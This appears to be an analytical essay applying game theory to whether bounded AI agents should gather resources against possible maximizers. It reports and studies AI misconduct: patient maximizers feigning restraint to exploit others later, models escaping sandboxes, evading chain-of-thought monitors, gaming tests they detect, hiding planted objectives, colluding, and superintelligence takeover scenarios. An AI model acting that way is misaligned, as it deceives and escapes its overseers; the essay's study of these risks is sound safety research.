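In a large population, the enforcer has to reduce d by a large proportion before bounded agents hold back. Suppose there are 100 agents, any maximizer can threaten everyone, and each rival has a 1% chance of being a maximizer. A bounded agent then holds back only if c/d is above 63%. If c is 1 and µ is zero, the enforcer has to reduce d from 20 to less than 1.6, by preventing or compensating for 92% of the loss.

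A fine that raised c from 1 to 13 would have the same effect on the bounded agents' choice but would leave them unprotected. A maximizer still accumulates if its gain µ exceeds c with the fine included. A fine that stops bounded agents but not maximizers is worse for the bounded agents than no fine.

A cap on holdings limits what any one rival can bring to an attack. If nobody may hold more than 100 units and an attacker needs three times the defender's stock, 34 units protect an agent from any single rival. Without a cap, the amount needed for safety would keep growing as a maximizer expanded. But since software is easy to copy, a cap on each agent is easy to evade. Three copies of one maximizer, each with 100 units, could together defeat even an agent at the cap. A workable cap would have to count all copies under common control as one holder.

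An enforcer strong enough to do this could itself be a maximizer, so agents that accept one have less to fear from each other but more to fear from the enforcer. If the enforcer is as likely as any other agent to be a maximizer, and can control all the others, the chance of a dangerous agent falls from 63% to 1% in the example with 100 agents. In that 1% of cases, though, nobody would be able to resist the enforcer.

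### One superintelligence or many?

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein examine a closely related question in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They ask whether one artificial superintelligence or several would shape the future, and which would be safer for people. All the AI systems in their models seek power, so the models contain no bounded agents.

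They begin with a thought experiment in which each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If many systems survive, about 10% of them will share those values, and humanity may be able to join a coalition. They tentatively judge the second outcome safer, but warn that people could become casualties of a long conflict among the systems.

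With many systems, some will almost certainly be friendly and some hostile. Having many systems is better than having one if a friendly minority can protect people, and worse if a hostile minority can destroy them. Which is true depends on whether one hostile system can reach everyone and whether the others can combine their defences.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main model, the leading system wins if the time it needs to attack is shorter than its rival's lag behind it plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. In one of their examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and the leader is almost certain to be able to win. In another, the average lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the leader's chance of being able to win is about 0.3%.

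Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that as the number of systems grows beyond two, defending becomes more attractive relative to attacking, and one system is less likely to end up in control. An attacker that wants sole control must defeat every other system and has to divide its resources among those fights. If it has a 90% chance against each rival, independently, it defeats all of them 35% of the time when there are ten and about 0.003% of the time when there are 99. Each system also faces more possible attackers, which makes a defence more valuable.

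This is only partly good news for bounded agents. Building a defence in the model is much the same as defensive accumulation, so the number of rivals that makes a takeover unlikely also gives everyone a reason to gather resources. A maximizer that fails to defeat all 99 rivals may still ruin many of them, and an agent whose goal depends on its own survival gains little if someone else stops the attacker later.

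Sanctions may also be harder to maintain when there are many agents. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a system might hesitate to attack if it would lose access to trade by failing. Fehr and Schmidt's theory gives a reason to doubt that the other agents would all refuse to trade. In one of their games, a player offers to split a sum of money with any one of several others. If just one of the others doesn't mind an unequal split, the only equilibrium is for the first player to keep everything, because the rest can't stop the deal by refusing. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people are like this, so a group of five would include at least one 83% of the time, and a group of 20 almost always would. A boycott of a maximizer could fail in the same way if one agent is willing to trade with it on any terms.

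The advantage that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see in numbers also shrinks if the defenders are alike. When 99 agents run the same software, an attacker that finds a way into one may have found a way into all of them, in which case the odds of defeating everyone are close to 90% again. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of networks of AI agents, where small changes in the agents or their connections can dramatically change the whole group's behavior. They also note that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, and such tests would not reveal how an agent behaves when it has hundreds of rivals.

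## Can a bounded agent prove that it is not a maximizer?

If bounded agents could convince one another that they want only what they have, most of them could stop accumulating. Saying so may not work, because a maximizer would say the same. A *signal* is anything an agent does to change what others believe about it, and it is credible to the extent that agents with other goals would not send it. Kydd worked out when peaceful states can send credible signals by taking risks, and Baliga and Sjöström found that even messages that carry no risk or commitment can sometimes prevent an arms race. Both results are about states, not AI agents, and both become less dependable if a maximizer is patient enough to behave well for a long time.

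### Why a build-up makes others suspicious

When a state builds up its forces, others sometimes conclude that it is more aggressive than they had thought. Scholars have often blamed psychological bias for this. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that rational states would react the same way. In his model, each of two states is either greedy or a security seeker, and each privately gathers intelligence about the other that is sometimes wrong. A security seeker is trusting or fearful depending on the intelligence it gathered. Neither state sees the other's intelligence, so each is unsure what the other wants and what the other believes about it.

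Suppose 20% of states are greedy and intelligence is wrong 10% of the time. A security seeker with reassuring intelligence (a trusting state) puts the chance that its rival is greedy at 2.7%, and one with alarming intelligence (a fearful state) puts it at 69%. In one of Kydd's equilibria, greedy and fearful states build and trusting states don't. Of every 1,000 rivals that look harmless to a trusting state, about 27 are greedy and build. About 97 of the other 973 also build, because their own intelligence wrongly indicated a threat. A trusting state that sees its rival build should therefore raise its estimate from 2.7% to 22% (27 out of 124), and a fearful state should go from 69% to 96%. If the rival doesn't build, it must be a trusting security seeker, and both estimates fall to zero.

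How much a rival's arms build-up should alarm a state depends on what the state thinks its rival believes. If the state is certain that the rival trusts it, only greed can explain the build-up, so it becomes certain that the rival is greedy. Its suspicion should not change if it is certain that the rival fears it, because a peaceful rival would have armed too. A government that takes its own good intentions for granted comes close to assuming that its rival trusts it, so it will be too suspicious when a frightened neighbour arms.

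Kydd also found conditions in which even fearful security seekers hold back to show that they are peaceful. Weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are expensive, are especially likely to do so. This is discouraging for AI agents, because an agent that can accumulate with almost no effort or loss saves almost nothing by holding back.

In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, another 1997 article, Kydd argued that security seekers can usually identify one another, because a greedy state would set back its own aims by leaving weak neighbours alone, building only defensive forces, or preaching peace to voters who would punish it for going to war. Kydd thought democracies were especially easy to judge because they argue about policy in public. An AI agent has no voters, but it may leave a record of how it treated weaker agents.

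### Signals that a maximizer won't copy

A state can't prove it is peaceful by making a concession that sacrifices nothing, since a greedy state would make it too, but a concession that is too dangerous won't be worth making even for a peaceful state. Kydd turned this into a theory of reassurance in 2000. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He discussed it in relation to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces by half a million troops.

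Yoder and Haynes illustrate Kydd's game with the payoffs below, restated here for bounded agents and maximizers instead of peaceful and hostile states.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Bounded agent | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Accumulate while the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both accumulate | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back while the rival accumulates | −1 | −1 |

The agents play twice and see each other's first move before making the second. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a number α that measures how much is at stake in the first round relative to the second. Let t be an agent's trust that its rival is bounded. In a single round, a bounded agent would hold back only if t were above one half.

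Suppose t is one third and α is 1. If bounded agents hold back in the first round and maximizers accumulate, the first round reveals everyone's type. A bounded agent that holds back gets 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages zero. In the second round it gets 2 if its rival also held back, so its total averages 2/3. If it accumulated in the first round, it would get 1/3 then and nothing later, because its rival would take it for a maximizer. A maximizer that accumulates gets 2/3 in the first round and nothing later. If it held back to imitate a bounded agent, it would average −1/3 in the first round and 2/3 in the second, when it exploits its rival, for a total of 1/3. Neither type therefore gains by acting like the other, and two bounded agents that began with little trust each become certain that the other is bounded.

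For other values of α and t, a bounded agent gets α(3t − 1) + 2t by holding back first and αt by accumulating. A maximizer gets 2αt by accumulating and α(2t − 1) + 2t by imitating. When t is below one half, the signal therefore separates the two types if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Trust | Lowest stakes that maximizers won't copy | Highest stakes that bounded agents will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
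| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The second limit is always above the first, which is why Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first, if they choose the right stakes. But when trust is low, the two limits are very close together. At 5% trust, the agents have to set the stakes of the first round at between 10% and 11% of those of the second, so they would have to know each other's payoffs very precisely.

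Yoder and Haynes explain that neither bounded agents nor maximizers hold back if the stakes are too high. If the stakes are too low, maximizers sometimes imitate bounded agents by holding back, so restraint raises trust but doesn't prove that an agent is bounded. When trust starts high and the stakes are low, everyone holds back in the first round, and the maximizers exploit the others in the second.

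Kydd's condition holds in this example for two reasons. Both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only the maximizer also passes up a profit when it holds back. And both benefit equally from being trusted in the second round, which raises each one's payoff from 0 to 2. If being trusted were worth much more to the maximizer, it might be more willing than the bounded agent to take the risk.

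### Entry requirements

A group can also decide in advance how demanding a signal must be. Kydd's *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001) applies this idea to the enlargement of NATO. Demanding conditions for membership can separate countries that want to cooperate from those that don't, because only the former will think membership is worth the effort. The "trust breaking" concerns the countries left outside, above all Russia, which may feel more threatened as NATO grows.

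Bounded agents could use entry requirements to keep maximizers out of a defensive pool. Suppose membership is worth 100 to a bounded agent. A maximizer has no use for the protection but could rob the pool of 1,000 after 20 periods, once the others rely on it. If it values each period's gains at 80% of the previous period's, the robbery is worth about 12 to it when it joins. An entry requirement equivalent to giving up between 12 and 100 would attract bounded agents and deter the maximizer. The requirement could be a deposit, or work done for the other members. Bounded agents that can't meet the requirement would have to stay outside, facing a pool that might turn against them.

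### How free messages can help

In the contagion model, everyone accumulates even if dominant strategy types are extremely rare. Baliga and Sjöström then let both agents send a message before they choose. These messages, which economists call *cheap talk*, don't affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. They seem unlikely to help, because every agent wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, and will say whatever makes that most likely.

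A code in which agents inclined to accumulate say "hawk" and the rest say "dove" doesn't work. Saying "hawk" would alarm an agent's rival, so the most aggressive agents would rather say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that if agents did divide this way, everyone would still accumulate.

Their Theorem 2 uses a code in which the most and the least aggressive agents both say "dove" and those in between say "hawk". For any probability below 1, if µ is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which agents hold back with at least that probability. Without messages, they would hold back with probability zero. The next table shows the solutions to their equations for the earlier example, where d is 10, µ is 0.1 and costs are uniform from 0 to 8.

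| Cost of accumulating | Share of agents | Message | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.20 | 15% | "Dove" | Accumulates |
| 1.20 to 1.72 | 6.5% | "Hawk" | Holds back only if the rival also said "hawk" |
| Above 1.72 | 78.5% | "Dove" | Holds back only if the rival also said "dove" |

Agents with the lowest costs are going to accumulate anyway, so they say "dove", because 78.5% of rivals hold back after "dove" and only 6.5% after "hawk". Agents with high costs also say "dove", because "hawk" would nearly always commit them to a high-cost race. An agent with a cost of 4 expects to lose about 3.7 if it says "hawk" and 1.8 if it says "dove", even though some of the other agents that say "dove" are lying.

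Agents in the middle care most about matching what their rival does. If they say "hawk", they always know what the rival will do, because two hawks both hold back and a hawk and a dove both accumulate. With a cost of 1.5, an agent expects to lose about 1.40 by saying "hawk", 1.42 by saying "dove" and then accumulating, and 1.60 by saying "dove" and trusting other doves. Two hawks can trust each other because a dominant strategy type would have said "dove".

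The messages stop contagion by creating a gap in the chain of intermediate agents. After both agents say "dove", each knows that the other's cost isn't between 1.20 and 1.72.

In this example, both agents hold back in 62% of meetings. In another 24%, one agent accumulates while the other trusts it and holds back, and in the remaining 14% both accumulate. Mutual restraint increases slowly as dominant strategy types become rarer. If their share of agents falls from 1.25% to 0.125%, both agents hold back in 85% of meetings. The share must fall to 0.00125% for that figure to reach 98%.

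Of all agents, 15% say "dove" and then accumulate, but only 1.25% are dominant strategy types, which do so whatever they expect their rival to do. The rest of the 15% would hold back if they were sure their rival would too, but accumulating takes them so little effort that they don't risk holding back. A bounded AI agent that can gather resources easily would probably be one of them.

Baliga and Sjöström also show that cheap talk cannot protect the honest doves completely. Any system of messages that prevents universal accumulation must let some dominant strategy types exploit agents that trusted them, because those types would never reveal themselves. The theorem does not guarantee that agents will use the code, either. They may ignore all messages, which is always possible with cheap talk, or settle on another equilibrium, in which both hold back only about half the time even when dominant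 strategy types are almost absent.

### The patient imitator

A maximizer that cares mainly about the distant future is more willing to pass up small gains now. In the two-round game, suppose it values the second round V times as much as before and nothing else changes. Imitating a bounded agent then brings it 2tV in the second round instead of 2t, so the lowest stakes at which it won't imitate one rise from 2t to 2tV.

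With trust at one third, doubling V raises those stakes from 0.67 to 1.33. Bounded agents will still risk up to 2, so they can reassure each other, but they have to risk more to do it. If V is 4, the stakes would have to be at least 2.67, which is more than any bounded agent will risk, so no level of stakes separates the two types. In general, the signal stops working when V is above 1/(1 − 2t). That limit is 3 when trust is one third but only 1.11 when trust is 5%, so when trust is very low, a maximizer needs very little extra patience to defeat the signal.

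If bounded agents are just as patient, and so also value the second round V times as much, they will risk V times as much for it and the signal will still work. But a maximizer has a reason to value the future more, because its possible winnings grow with the available resources, while a bounded agent's goal stays the same size. If the prize for exploiting a trusting rival grows by 10% a period and the maximizer doesn't discount the future, V passes 3 after 12 periods.

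Greed without patience is less of a problem. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) likewise finds that the greediest states reveal themselves, because they would rather pursue their aims at once than wait. In the example, if a maximizer gained ten times as much from exploiting a rival in each round, the lowest credible stakes at one-third trust would rise only from 0.67 to 0.95, because imitating a bounded agent would also mean giving up ten times as much in the first round.

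An entry requirement can also fail if maximizers are patient. The maximizer that valued each period's gains at 80% of the previous period's would pay at most 12 to join the pool and rob it later. At 90% it would pay up to 122, and at 99% up to 818. A bounded agent pays no more than 100, so any price high enough to keep out the more patient maximizers keeps out bounded agents too.

Cheap talk is even less of an obstacle to a patient maximizer, which would say "dove" in any case. The messages help only because such agents are rare. If the maximizer waits until it can take everything, its patience increases d. By Baliga and Sjöström's equations, the equilibrium in the example disappears when d reaches about 40. With d at 100, it exists again if dominant strategy types are ten times rarer, and both agents then hold back in 76% of meetings.

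Baliga and Sjöström describe Hitler's diplomacy as an insincere dovish strategy of this kind. In 1935 he accepted a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, and he signed other treaties he didn't intend to respect. Goebbels said in 1940 that Germany's enemies had left it alone during the risky years, until it was better armed than they were.

### When nobody knows how patient a rival is

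Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, studied states that are unsure of a rival's patience as well as its goals. Such a state has trouble telling how much the rival gave up to make a friendly gesture, and therefore how strong the gesture is as evidence of its goals. His example is Kaiser Wilhelm II, who by 1890 wanted colonies and a fleet to challenge Britain's. His government hid these aims until 1897 and stayed on good terms with the British. Haynes argues that it stopped hiding them partly because the rise of the Social Democrats at home increased its need for quick successes abroad. Waiting longer might have served it better, since the Second Boer War was about to weaken Britain.

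Haynes finds that impatience makes signals more credible under some conditions, because impatient states are less willing to make sacrifices for a deception that only benefits them later. Under other conditions, impatience encourages states to hedge, which makes it harder for peaceful states to show that they are peaceful. He also finds that uncertainty about patience can make cooperation possible in a wider range of cases.

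In the game above, suppose trust is one third, α is 1 and V is 4 for a quarter of the maximizers. These patient maximizers imitate bounded agents, and the rest don't. An agent that sees its rival hold back then raises its trust to two thirds. That is enough for cooperation in the second round, although the agent would be certain if no maximizer were patient. If every maximizer were known to be that patient, no signal would separate the types.

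How patient AI agents would be is an open question. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon has little reason to wait, unless it expects its successor to share its goal.

### Giving up future gains

Yoder argues that models of reassurance have made credible signalling look easier than it is. One reason is that the balance of power may shift. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while others can still hold it back, so its current behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. A maximizer that grows faster than its rivals is in the same position. While the others together could still defeat it, even an impatient maximizer might behave exactly like a bounded agent.

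A patient imitator gives up gains now to collect more later, so a signal meant to rule it out should take away the later gains. The agent in the stores example would lose nothing by accepting a permanent limit of 30 units if it had no rivals. A maximizer would lose everything it could ever have held above 30, and that loss would be worse the more it cared about the future, so patience makes this signal harder to copy.

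However, the agent does have rivals, and Yoder also argues that the most prominent signals of peaceful intent usually make even an honest sender more vulnerable. An agent that can never hold more than 30 units can't keep up with a maximizer that grows, so it would be safe only if others accepted limits too or promised to defend it. Yoder adds that a concession on one issue may reveal little about other issues. If an agent limits its computing power, its rivals may still wonder whether it really wants money.

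The limit must also be impossible to undo. An agent's promise to stay below 30 units isn't credible if the agent can later break it or leave a copy of itself where the limit doesn't apply. Rivals would therefore need some way to check that it can do neither, for instance by inspecting its code.

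## What could AI agents know about one another's goals?

A government judges a rival by its history, its weapons, its politicians' public arguments and reports from spies. A new AI agent offers little of this evidence. But many agents run on the same model, inspectors can in principle open their code, and their developers test them thousands of times and publish some of the results. A bounded agent could base its belief p on any of these.

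### Copies of one model

Copies of one model probably share many of their goals, so whatever an agent learns about one copy also bears on the rest. Suppose a bounded agent has 100 rivals and gives each a 1% chance of being a maximizer. In one population, the rivals' goals are independent. In the other, all 100 are copies of one model, and either all or none are maximizers.

| | Independent rivals | Copies of one model |
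|---|---|---|
| Expected number of maximizers | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that there are none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 are maximizers | practically zero | 1% |
| p for the others once one rival proves to be a maximizer | 1% | 100% |

If any single maximizer can threaten everyone and the threshold is 5%, the agent accumulates among independent rivals and holds back among copies. But if the copies turn out to be maximizers, the agent has no allies, whereas 100 other agents could pool their defences against a lone maximizer among independent rivals. If the lack of allies raises d from 20 to more than 100 while c stays at 1, the threshold c/d falls below 1% and the agent accumulates among copies too.

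An agent also learns far more from watching rivals when they are copies of the same model. Suppose bounded agents never take unguarded resources, while maximizers take them half the time. After seeing ten independent rivals leave such resources alone, the agent still puts p, the probability that a rival is a maximizer, at 1% for an eleventh. If all eleven are copies of one model, p falls to about 0.001%. However, copies of a patient maximizer would all wait. If one in five possible maximizer models is patient enough never to take anything early, p can't fall below about 0.2%, however many copies the agent watches.

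An agent that runs on the same model as its rival could also infer the rival's goals from its own. This works only if it knows its own goals and if copies share them. Developers' customers give copies different instructions, so one copy may keep a company's accounts while another seeks the highest possible return. A model is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developer intended, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates "pervasive" from "context-dependent" misalignment. The company considers unknown, severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but it acknowledges that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Observing many copies does little to rule these out. If each copy has a separate 1% chance of becoming a maximizer because of its instructions, knowing one copy's goals does not help the agent predict another's.

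Copies also have to be the same version for one to be a reliable guide to another. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. An agent that relied on the record of Mythos 5 would have greatly overestimated how often Mythos 5.2 would do this.

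### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents could go further and show each other their programs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

One such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching, because any other program meets defection. But the arrangement breaks easily. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code is enough to end cooperation. (The "bounded agents" of that title have limited computing power, not limited goals.)

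A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain that DupocBot can't be exploited, since it cooperates only when the opponent provably will too. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though it seems circular for each to need a proof about the other first.

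Applied to resources, this would solve two of a bounded agent's problems. An agent whose program accumulates unless it can prove that the rival's program will hold back never suffers the loss d, and two agents with such programs needn't guess which equilibrium the other expects. Nor does either agent need to know what its rival wants. A maximizer prefers mutual restraint to mutual accumulation because restraint saves the cost c, so it too could gain by submitting a program that provably holds back. But the maximizer would be bound only while that program controlled its actions.

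Such results are hard to extend by intuition. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some designs cooperate with each other when one would expect them to defect, and that others defect when one would expect them to cooperate. It argues that even the outcomes of single games between transparent players are still poorly understood.

Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent, for example that both belong to the same model family. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was higher. Transparency also increased cooperation in settings where more successful programs became more common over time. They consider this a danger as well as a benefit, because developers rely on some AI agents to check others, and agents that know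 more about one another may collude more easily.

### Revealing a secret only to those who reveal theirs

A bounded agent may have reasons to keep its code private even if revealing it would prove the agent's goals. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 would reject, leading to war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 2 may therefore refuse, and the two go to war even though inspection was possible.

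In DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy, an agent commits to reveal its private information only to rivals that have made the same commitment and will carry out the agreed actions. It also commits to help punish all other rivals, and reveals nothing to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents able to make this commitment can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided each does at least as well as it would under punishment.

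They also design a program that does this by simulating the other players to see whether they would disclose and cooperate. To keep the simulations from running forever, the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A rival that breaks the arrangement can gain at most

ū((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of ū.

Even with this flaw, such a program could make restraint much safer. Suppose it wrongly holds back against a maximizer 2% of the time and accumulates the other 98% of the time. With c = 1, d = 200 and µ = 0, it loses about 5 on average when it meets a maximizer (0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 1) and nothing when it meets another bounded agent with the same program. An agent that always accumulates loses 1. The program therefore does better when p is below about 20%, whereas the ordinary threshold for these payoffs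 is 0.5%.

The theorem assumes that agents can't disclose false information. In practice, an agent would also have to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour. And the code must not be able to detect whether it is running in a simulation or the real game, since otherwise it could cooperate only in simulations. DiGiovanni and Clifton state that no present AI system has the transparency and commitment ability their results require.

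Goals are also hard to identify in neural networks, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, with no line of code that specifies a goal. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that neural networks could implement their program if learned strategies replaced some of its fixed parts, but they leave open how to do this. They also doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated. An agent with a full copy of its rival could still run the copy and watch what it does, but the value of this test depends on the copy behaving as the original would.

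### Looking for a hidden goal

Researchers have tested how well auditors can discover a model's goals by planting goals in models and then searching for them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about errors in the automatic graders used in training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then did whatever it believed the graders would rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. A rival agent that knew exactly which behaviours the developer had rewarded would still have misjudged how broad the model's goal was.

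In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI auditor then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. One of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the auditor used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the target.

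The auditor did less well with *interpretability* tools, which examine a network's internal activity instead of its answers. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. One tool, meant to steer models towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

For a bounded agent, an audit with a 58% detection rate would be useful but far from conclusive. If the audit never accuses a harmless model, a clean result reduces p from 5% to 2.2%, or from 1% to 0.4%. Reducing p from 1% to 0.003%, the threshold for an agent that accumulates almost without effort, would take seven independent clean audits. Audits of the same model are unlikely to be independent, because some training methods make a behaviour hard for every tool to find. Assuming no false accusations is also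 optimistic, since as many as nine of the auditor's ten guesses could be wrong in a run that counted as a success. However, the auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might find more.

### Models that notice tests

Developers also test their models in staged situations, but capable models increasingly recognize these as tests. Newer models may recognize a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to earlier ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model that behaves differently when it notices a test can lead the developer to overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in use.

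Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a test by OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether models respect warnings. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. The results depended on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

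Although the study covered only six models and matched tests to real cases only roughly, the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real work. A bounded agent could therefore use such scores to rank its rivals by risk, but it would have less reason to treat a score as the probability that a rival will misbehave.

Anthropic reports a similar difficulty with Mythos 5.2, which left its sandbox in only 3.1% of scenarios. The model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a related measurement, in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for awareness that the model didn't voice. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of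 a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an outsider can't correct the 3.1% figure for the effect of test awareness.

Chinese models have this problem too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

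### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a *chain of thought*. A developer that reads this text may learn why a model gathered resources, and not only that it did. The reason would be the most useful thing to know for an agent trying to tell a bounded rival from a maximizer.

A model's chain of thought has become a less dependable source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests, though OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't rely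 on the chain of thought. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests.

Design choices could make a model's reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of an architecture called a looped Transformer. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

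Interpretability can sometimes reveal what an agent's text leaves out. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. That rules out simple ignorance as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the model wanted resources, since it was serving someone else's goal.

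All these methods depend on access that a rival agent normally lacks. A developer can read its own model's reasoning and internal activity, while other companies' agents must rely on what that developer publishes. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. A favourable report from a competitor is weaker evidence than an inspection, because the competitor gains if others trust its agents.

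### How many deployed agents seek resources without limit?

These evaluations and safety reports count events and compare models. None gives the share of deployed agents that are unbounded maximizers, or that have any lasting disposition to seek resources, and either share would be hard to infer from event counts or model comparisons.

The largest count of unauthorized access to outside systems comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real third-party systems, or one in about 120 million. An earlier scan covered only some 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because most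 of the larger set gave the models no comparable opportunity. The incidents are also weak evidence about the models' goals, because the models had been told in the test that they were in a simulation without internet access.

The sandbox results have a better denominator, because most scenarios gave the model a reason to escape. But the 3.1% rate doesn't show what share of copies are maximizers, since every copy might break out in the same few scenarios to finish a task with a clear end. The rate is closer to p in the contagion model, the probability that a rival will accumulate for any reason, though only for situations that resemble the test.

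To measure the share of agents that are unbounded maximizers, researchers would have to give agents all the resources their tasks need and then observe whether they keep gathering more. The share would also change as customers gave their agents new instructions. Even developers revise their estimates. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, the report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic attributed a higher estimate of risk to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents.

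### The costs of a wrong belief

A bounded agent accumulates unnecessarily if it overestimates the share of unbounded maximizers, and is left exposed if it underestimates it. With c = 1, d = 20 and µ = 0, the threshold is 5%. The table compares the agent's average loss with what it would lose if it knew the true share, assuming other bounded agents don't accumulate.

| True share | Agent's p | Its choice | Average loss | Loss if it knew the share |
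|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | Accumulates | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | Accumulates | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1% | Holds back | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1% | Holds back | 10 | 1 |

The agent can lose at most c = 1 by overestimating and up to d − c = 19 by underestimating. An agent that considered only its own losses would therefore rather be too suspicious than too trusting.

Needless suspicion does much more harm to the population as a whole. A bounded agent that accumulates out of mistaken fear inflicts loss d on any rival that held back. Suppose there are no maximizers, but one agent in ten wrongly puts p above its threshold. The others then face a 10% chance of meeting an agent that accumulates. That exceeds their own 5% threshold, so they have reason to accumulate too, even if they know that nobody is a maximizer.

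Better evidence therefore helps even when it is far from perfect. An agent with p at exactly 5% loses 1 on average whichever choice it makes. If it can first commission an audit that flags 58% of maximizers and no bounded agents, its average loss falls to about 0.45. If each side can read the other's audit results, it also learns what the other believes about it, which helps to stop contagion.

But agents that rely on the same evidence make the same mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that the AI evaluators behind that report came largely from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If a thousand bounded agents trust one audit that failed to identify a model as a maximizer, all of them will be unprepared for every copy of that model.

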